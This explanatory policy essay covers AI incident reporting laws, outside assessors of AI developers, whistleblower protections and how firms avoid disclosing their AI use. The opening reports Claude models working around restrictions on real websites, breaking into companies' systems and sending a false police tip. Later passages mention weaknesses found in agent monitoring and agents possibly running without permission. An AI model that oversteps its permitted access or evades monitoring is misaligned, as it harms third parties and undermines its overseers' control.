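Anthropic had already reported that some of its Claude models broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. On October 9 it disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During evaluations and internal work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet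 access for all its internal evaluations.

In one case from July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A false tip is too minor to count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, so the law set no deadline for reporting it. As with OpenAI, much of the problem was that Anthropic took a long time to notice.

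Other American laws cover only parts of such cases. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that every state requires companies to notify people after certain leaks of personal data. That duty and the SEC's rule on material cyber incidents might apply to the company that suffers a break-in even when they don't apply to the developer whose model caused it. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

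### The EU inquiries

The EU's code of practice seems to fit the OpenAI attack better. A break-in at another company could plausibly count as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, and signatories must report such breaches within five days.

By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December.

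OpenAI may have a stronger defence than Anthropic. Even on Apollo's reading, the act doesn't apply to testing before a company puts a model into service, and the models in the July attack were unreleased. This exemption, in Article 2(8), doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant its test to stay isolated. The Commission's case would be much stronger if OpenAI's staff were already using those models for other work. Anthropic's report covers internal use as well as evaluations, so Anthropic can't rely on the testing exemption for some of the cases in it.

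### Bills in Congress

By mid-September 2026, Congress had not passed a law specifically for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Merken and Scarcella. IFP describes two bills that would require reports on internal models.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would extend the states' approach to the whole country. Developers would publish a framework covering decisions to use a model internally, send the US Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The summaries would have the same weakness as California's unless officials could also see the evidence behind them.

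The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would go further by requiring some reports based on what a model can do, before it causes any harm. Developers would have to report an internal model that, "when unprompted", shows it can materially speed up or automate AI research. This comes closer than any state law to the early warning that researchers want. But models at AI companies mostly do research because staff ask them to. If a request from staff counts as a prompt, the bill could miss most of the automation that is already happening.

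A federal law could also replace some of the state rules. California and New York would each let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least as strict, if state officials approve it. Congress could override state rules directly, even with a weaker law, and SB 53 explicitly does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### The voluntary framework for new models

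A federal executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

In practice, companies may have less choice. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these interventions amount to licensing.

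The framework counts the government's 30 days of access back from a model's release, much as the EU code does with its deadline for risk assessments, so it may never apply to a model that stays inside the company. If it had applied to Mythos Preview, with the announcement counting as the release, officials could have had access from March 8, 12 days after Anthropic's staff got the model. If a company kept a model in-house for six months before releasing it, staff could use it for five months before the government's 30 days began.

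The public can't judge how well the arrangement works. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

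## Who checks what AI developers say about their internal use?

California officials receive summaries of developers' risk assessments without the evidence behind them. The few outsiders who have seen such evidence mostly work for nonprofits, especially METR, and saw it because the developers agreed to show them. METR has used this access to find faults in what Anthropic told the public. But Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's most important report on the company.

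### What developers volunteer

AI developers publish two main kinds of document about the dangers of their models. A system card comes out with a new model and describes how the developer tested it. A risk report gives the developer's argument about how dangerous its models are, including those that only its staff use. A developer can publish a risk report without launching a model, so the report can cover models that are never released.

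In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, whether customers or its own staff were using them. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so reviewers could see what the public version left out. In March 2026, METR also reviewed an unredacted copy of a report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

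Risk reports are hard to compare because each company chooses which questions to answer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, put the same questions about internal use to OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It asked whether outside safety tests came before or after a model's broad internal deployment. One company said before, another said after, and a third said that only certain tests had come first. The institute also asked what safety testing each company required for broad internal use. One had no formal requirements, while another said it made the same effort as for an external release.

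OpenAI chose none of the standard answers to the second question. It wrote that models with "Critical" capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy, would need extra safeguards during development, and that it had no such models yet. The institute then asked which safeguards each company required for internal use, such as logging all inputs and outputs and keeping the logs for at least 30 days. OpenAI referred back to its previous answer, so readers couldn't tell whether it kept such logs, though it may well have.

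A shared questionnaire makes vague answers easier to spot because every company chooses from the same options. But companies fill it in themselves, so when one ticks the box for logging, readers have to trust that it keeps logs.

### METR's pilot with four companies

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR look at more than their written answers. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company supplied the same kinds of access and information:

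- its most capable internal model or models, including the raw text of their reasoning
- non-public information about what those models could do
- details of how the company used and monitored AI internally
- information on how fast its AI was improving

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR used the approved information to write one public report, published in May. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after hearing their comments, but it did not need their approval to publish. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval.

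METR assessed whole companies instead of individual models. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started running without permission on a small scale, but couldn't have withstood a serious effort to stop them. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise in late 2026.

Any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before asking for that approval, so a company could apparently have read its report and then left. The public knows that four companies finished the pilot, but not how many started it. If six had joined and the two with the worst findings had left, readers would still have seen a report on four companies. Employers in New York City can hide a bad bias audit in much the same way, though they break the law if they keep using the tool.

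A company could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it admits was subjective. It says some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR acknowledges that it accepted these terms because it depends on good relationships with the companies. That dependence influenced both the pilot's design and smaller decisions. METR challenged relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Government bank inspectors might feel similar pressures, but a bank can't refuse its next inspection because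 the last one was harsh.

The access still produced information that outsiders could not have found in public documents. METR's *Progress Report* says the organisation could put a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed. In separate three-week exercises, METR staff tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents and found new weaknesses in both.

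### Anthropic's February claim

One claim by Anthropic shows what a reviewer can add. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main reason was that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability were no longer informative because models had become too good at them, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

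METR had seen the questions and thought the survey was weak evidence. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. Even if all 16 respondents had ticked it, the survey couldn't have shown that the chance was very low.

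Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the company had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also worried that following up only with people who had given worrying answers could make the results more reassuring. It saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure.

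METR also pointed out that showing AI can't fully automate research doesn't rule out AI speeding it up dramatically. Progress could still become much faster if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction.

METR published its review on May 8. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field of research since its release. If Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 only internally, the lack of public reports would have meant very little.

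The review was also partly out of date before it began. METR started its official work on March 6, but Anthropic's staff had been using a more capable model, Mythos Preview, since February 24. METR notes that its conclusions don't apply to Mythos.

Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, although METR could say publicly that it was conducting one. Anthropic neither blocked the review nor redacted anything. METR expected the company to correct its account of the missing answer, and published a second version of the review that reflected the expected changes.

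### Has progress doubled in speed?

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

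METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both descriptions are true, but "less than two" could also describe a speed-up of 1.2.

METR published two documents about this on November 5. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

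The second was the estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", a broader claim than METR's finding about well-specified tasks.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached that estimate. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure, an index that combines many test scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

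The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Alternative methods gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR also guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it is very unsure. If the speed of progress has gone from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and other causes, such as more computing power, for 0.2.

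### The missing evidence

Readers can't check much of this themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

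This concern is reasonable, because if the evidence revealed a better way to train models, publishing it could speed up the whole industry. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know more about what is missing than they did after the pilot. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers can reasonably rely on an assessor's conclusions when the evidence points clearly in one direction, but other experts need to see the evidence when experts could reasonably disagree about it.

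*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had made a similar argument in September. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She argues that developers' safety claims are usually too vague for anyone to verify, so assessors should focus on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then draw their own conclusions, and companies could learn from one another's safety practices. Outsiders could also judge the assessors, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from choosing a friendly one.

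Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. She thinks METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face came fairly close to her ideal, in which a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. The November estimate falls well short of that standard.

On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1 that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on observations of its current models. METR's review, by contrast, covered models that already existed in July. The timing doesn't show that METR's work led to Anthropic's statement.

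### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's reviews began as separate projects, each with its own terms. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier developer to give outside assessors ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to providing it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to six METR staff, whom it likened to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, though it isn't clear how narrow these will be in practice. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR's November estimate came out after the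 announcement, but work on it had begun in August, and Anthropic could redact anything non-public.

OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. The table below compares the arrangements, using the assessors' announcements and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

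| Assessor | What it examines | Scale | Limits on what the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six staff, continuing | Narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight, including during internal use | Six staff, four months | Redactions; restrictions on using what employees say |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks from early December | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
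| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one type of training; monitoring systems | Two planned assessments | Redactions |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Not specified | Mainly writes for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of OpenAI's terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

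Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about models that OpenAI has already released. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access and redactions. If Transluce finds a serious problem in an unreleased model, the committee can act on it, but outsiders won't be able to tell whether it did.

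Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) deals more directly with internal use, since one of its four questions is whether models try to subvert oversight during internal deployment. Under the pilot, OpenAI can't demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions limit its conclusions.

However, Apollo can't freely publish what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can still disclose the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company a say over testimony that might embarrass it.

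NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the assessors, they must tell the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

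Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since OpenAI set it up voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but argues that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. That seems right, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and had no access to Slack would struggle to do most jobs. These are pilots, though, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027.

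### How independent are the assessors?

Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough to be a check at all.

One objection is that the outside evaluators have financial ties to AI developers. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Gyges estimates that these tokens are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through the research organisation RAND, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Transluce also refuses payment from OpenAI but uses computing power that OpenAI pays for.

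These benefits are hard to avoid, because assessors need to run the models they assess. They would be more worrying if METR couldn't stay open without them. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it probably doesn't depend on free tokens, though it does need access to the companies.

Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an audit. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

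METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The field is small, and people who can judge evidence about frontier models often know people who build them, but these ties are still a problem.

METR is also much smaller than the companies it assesses. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands. Six people can investigate a few important questions well, but they can't follow everything a company does with its models.

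Gyges's most important point is that Anthropic, unlike a bank with its examiners, can end the arrangement. An assessor that might lose its access has a reason to be gentle, and METR admitted that it sometimes was gentle in its pilot.

Still, METR provides some check. It told the public that Anthropic had miscounted an answer, that the February evidence was inadequate and that the company might already have crossed its own threshold. An assessor that wanted only to please Anthropic wouldn't have published these findings. METR's record suggests that it will criticise a company's reasoning, but it hasn't yet had to tell the public that a company's models are too dangerous to use, which would be a harder test of the relationship.

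In September, Apollo Research set out its own conditions in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It wants assessors to test specific safety claims and publish the results, following auditing practices from other high-risk industries. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if companies give the assessors' findings little weight in decisions. Large developers will at least be unable to opt out of the Illinois audits, although they will still choose their auditors.

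### What whistleblowers can reveal

Employees may know what a company has left out of the information it gives assessors. California's SB 53 bans frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Employees can report to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

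These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but an engineer who notices a problem while training a model may not. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting conduct that seems illegal. But much of what worries people about internal AI use is legal, such as a company letting AI do most of its research.

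The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would protect more people, covering contractors and former employees as well as current staff. They could report that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company broke no law. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, then go to federal court if the department took more than 180 days to decide. Employers couldn't make workers sign these rights away.

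The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The EU's AI Office also accepts anonymous reports.

Insiders have revealed some events that companies hadn't disclosed. In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. The following month, the newspaper cited people familiar with the incident in reporting that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public.

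Other disclosures showed why insiders had said so little. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. That July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements also discouraged staff from going to regulators.

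All these accounts reached the public through journalists, but SB 53 and the federal bill mainly protect employees who report to officials or within the company, so an engineer who calls a reporter may have no protection. Starting in January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to publish anonymised, aggregated information about employees' reports every year, which will give the public some indication of how many employees use the official route there.

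## How do firms avoid disclosure?

When a firm doesn't disclose its use of AI, it may be breaking a rule, lawfully avoiding one, or unaware of what AI it uses. Each problem needs a different remedy, but outsiders often can't tell which one it is.

Suppose three employers in New York City have posted no bias audit. A hotel ranks applicants only by a machine's score and ignores the hiring law. A bank gives the score slightly less weight than a recruiter's opinion, so its tool falls outside the city's narrowed definition of those the law covers. At a law firm, a recruiter pastes CVs into a chatbot without telling anyone, a practice known as shadow AI.

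Fines might deter the hotel, but the bank can't be fined unless the city changes its rule. The law firm may also be breaking the law, but its managers can't disclose a chatbot they don't know about.

A firm can avoid disclosure without intending to. The bank may have chosen its weights to avoid an audit, or because it trusts its recruiters more than the software. A firm can also sincerely believe that a rule doesn't cover it until a court decides that it does.

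### The credit agency that said it didn't decide

When two companies share a decision, each can say that the other owes the explanation. This happened to a woman the courts call OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she thought were wrong.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to reveal the factors behind the score or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its business partners, and that they made the decisions.

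If SCHUFA was right that it hadn't decided anything, it didn't owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The lender couldn't have explained the score either, because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates it.

The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU Court whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The EU Court considered three conditions:

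1. **There must be a decision.** The court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
2. **It must be solely automated.** SCHUFA's calculation was.
3. **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a score is too low, banks refuse the loan in almost all cases.

The court concluded that the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A narrower reading would have risked letting firms circumvent the law. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the agency, which has the information. It also makes such scoring illegal unless a GDPR exception applies, such as explicit consent.

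The ruling closes the gap only where the score largely determines the outcome. If a lender refused 60% of applicants with low scores, and its loan officers accepted the rest on other evidence, the scoring agency could argue that its score was only one influence. If that argument succeeded, OQ would again be without the disclosure she sought. The ruling also came more than five years after she complained.

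### A signature every 1.2 seconds

Many rules apply only if a machine decides alone or mostly alone, so a firm can stay outside them by having a person approve the result. How much that person has to do is often unclear. The best-documented dispute about this was over whether a doctor's signature at the American health insurer Cigna meant that a doctor had made the decision. It didn't involve an AI disclosure law.

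Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If a claim doesn't match, the system flags it for denial, and a company doctor signs off. PxDx is much simpler than modern AI, and Cigna (2025) denies that it is even an "algorithm". But the same question would arise if a language model did the flagging.

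In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Former employees told the reporters that the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patients' records.

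Cigna sent one patient, Nick van Terheyden, a letter refusing to pay for a $350 blood test because it wasn't "medically necessary". A Cigna doctor had signed the letter. Van Terheyden, himself a doctor, kept appealing until an independent reviewer ruled that the test was justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told the reporters that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna argued that its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code and the relevant coverage policy before approving a denial. It also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate.

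The filing comes from a proposed class action that patients brought in California in July 2023. The plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd held that Cigna's reading, which would have let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", was contrary to the plain language of the plans. He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

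At that stage, a judge must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd didn't rule on whether the doctors really took 1.2 seconds. He dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits themselves. The remaining questions are whether Cigna breached its duties to plan members and whether it broke California's rules on fair business practices.

The patients had trouble working out whether PxDx had reviewed their insurance claims. Cigna's medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that three of the six plaintiffs had no such letters. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge dismissed their legal claims about the system. A firm can also name a system in a letter without making clear to the patient what it does. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, received a letter indicating that PxDx had reviewed his claim, but according to the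 complaint, he learned that Cigna was using an algorithm in this way only from the ProPublica article.

Cigna has since produced nearly 2.1 million pages in discovery, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). A separate *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another plaintiff in August 2026, leaving two. That month, the parties proposed a schedule under which they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action.

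Regulators have tried to define real human review more precisely, as in California's new privacy rules, but a firm could formally meet such conditions without really reviewing cases. Time per case is a better test, and Cigna had the figures because it sent its doctors monthly scorecards of the cases they had handled. The public learned of these figures because reporters saw internal records.

### Models under 10^26 operations

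California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer. Some of these set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

A developer can't get under the threshold by splitting training into stages, because SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. If a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, then spends another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the finished model. The law would still cover it if the developer did the extra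 training a year later and gave the result a new name.

Anthropic's figure seems to use the same method. According to the forum user backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), the company clarified on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

Counting computing power is harder when a developer uses an old model to train a new one from scratch. If a large model writes practice problems for training a smaller one, the smaller model benefits from the computing power used to train the large one. But the smaller model isn't a modified version of the large one, so SB 53's wording doesn't clearly include that computing power.

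A developer that has trained a model above the threshold has to follow the law, but it could still use a smaller model, below the threshold, throughout its own research without including that model in the summaries it sends to the state.

There is no sign that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid the law. Cheaper training is valuable in itself, and the company published the information even though doing so gives competitors a hint about its efficiency. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

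McCandlish argued that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the attack on Hugging Face outside the rules. But even with a lower threshold, the attack might not have met SB 53's definition of an incident. McCandlish also acknowledged that Anthropic can't see how much computing power other developers use.

Laboratories usually keep the amount of compute used to train their models secret, and McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. According to Kwon and Casper, regulators need this figure to establish that the law covers a model, but may have no power to demand it until they have established that. A company that wrongly placed a model below the law's compute threshold could therefore go unnoticed.

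A lower threshold would help for a while. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in about two years. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the American advocacy group ARI, therefore calls for regular reviews of the threshold and an eventual switch to a definition based on what models can do. For now it would keep 10^26 and add a second condition, that the developer has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A developer would have to meet both conditions to be covered, so the second can only reduce the number of companies included.

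A definition based on capabilities would need more than one measure. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet scored almost the same on a standard measure of the first stage of training. But on Anthropic's index of overall capabilities, they scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan warns that if developers agreed to limit only the first stage, they might shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which could create new safety risks.

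### Who answers for bought software?

A firm that buys AI can say that only the vendor knows how the system works, and the vendor can say that its customers make the decisions, as Workday has argued in court. There is less evidence of employers or lenders using their vendors as a reason not to give an explanation. But many would struggle to give one, because they know little about how their vendors' systems work.

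The EU Court dealt with this problem in SCHUFA by holding the supplier responsible for the score. Colorado's August draft rules instead put the duty to explain on the deployer. This is simpler for applicants, who know which employer rejected them but usually not whose software it used.

Colorado's approach works less well if a few vendors dominate the market and refuse to provide more detail. A small employer can't force a large software company to explain its product, so it may have to choose between breaking the rule and doing without the tool. Suing the vendor, as Derek Mobley did, puts pressure on the company that can change the software, but a lawsuit takes years.

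### Vague text and missing evidence

A firm can meet a disclosure duty and still reveal very little. Kwon and Casper note that the EU's code of practice lets developers define their own risk levels and decide which risks are acceptable. A developer could describe internal use as lower-risk because only employees have access, and apply weaker safeguards. It would still be following its published policy, so readers would have to judge whether the policy itself was adequate. Kwon and Casper describe this as a possibility under the code and do not claim to have seen a company do it.

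Readers can see a redaction if the company marks it. SB 53 requires developers to describe and justify their redactions as far as possible, but this doesn't help with evidence that a company never put in the document. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February 2026 risk report, but METR found that the report relied "substantially on non-public evidence", including internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of faster progress. An ordinary reader of the full report could not have checked its main argument.

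The partial remedy so far is for an assessor to list the missing evidence, as METR did in November. The list keeps readers from judging the strength of a case by the document's length or confident tone, though the evidence itself remains undisclosed.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep details of their monitoring systems secret, but a company with a weak system could give the same reasons.

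### Nothing measured, nothing to report

A firm can't disclose a figure it has never calculated. A developer that assesses the risks of its internal use less often has less to report to California, and Workday says the data it gave the plaintiffs contains no ages. Neither example proves that a firm avoided measuring something in order to hide it. Employers also have a respectable reason not to collect applicants' ages, since they might be tempted to use them.

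It is becoming harder for AI developers to excuse nondisclosure by saying they don't know how much of their research AI does, because Anthropic has shown that a developer can measure it. Other large developers could probably do the same, but no American state requires them to.

If firms were required to publish figures on their AI use, they could misreport them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log everything they use their computing power for and publish a summary. In one of their examples, research on making models more capable takes 66% of a company's compute in normal times and 20% under an agreed slowdown. A company that wanted to look compliant might record some of this research as safety work or customer service.

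Dean and Larsen expect this sort of pressure and think their basic method couldn't withstand it. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. These loopholes are predictions, because no company has yet had to publish such figures under an agreed slowdown.

### Checking reports against the air

To find out whether firms misreport, researchers need an independent measurement to compare with the reports, and they have one for air pollution. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of certain chemicals they release each year, and the government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories don't have to take new measurements for these reports and can submit a reasonable estimate if they have none.

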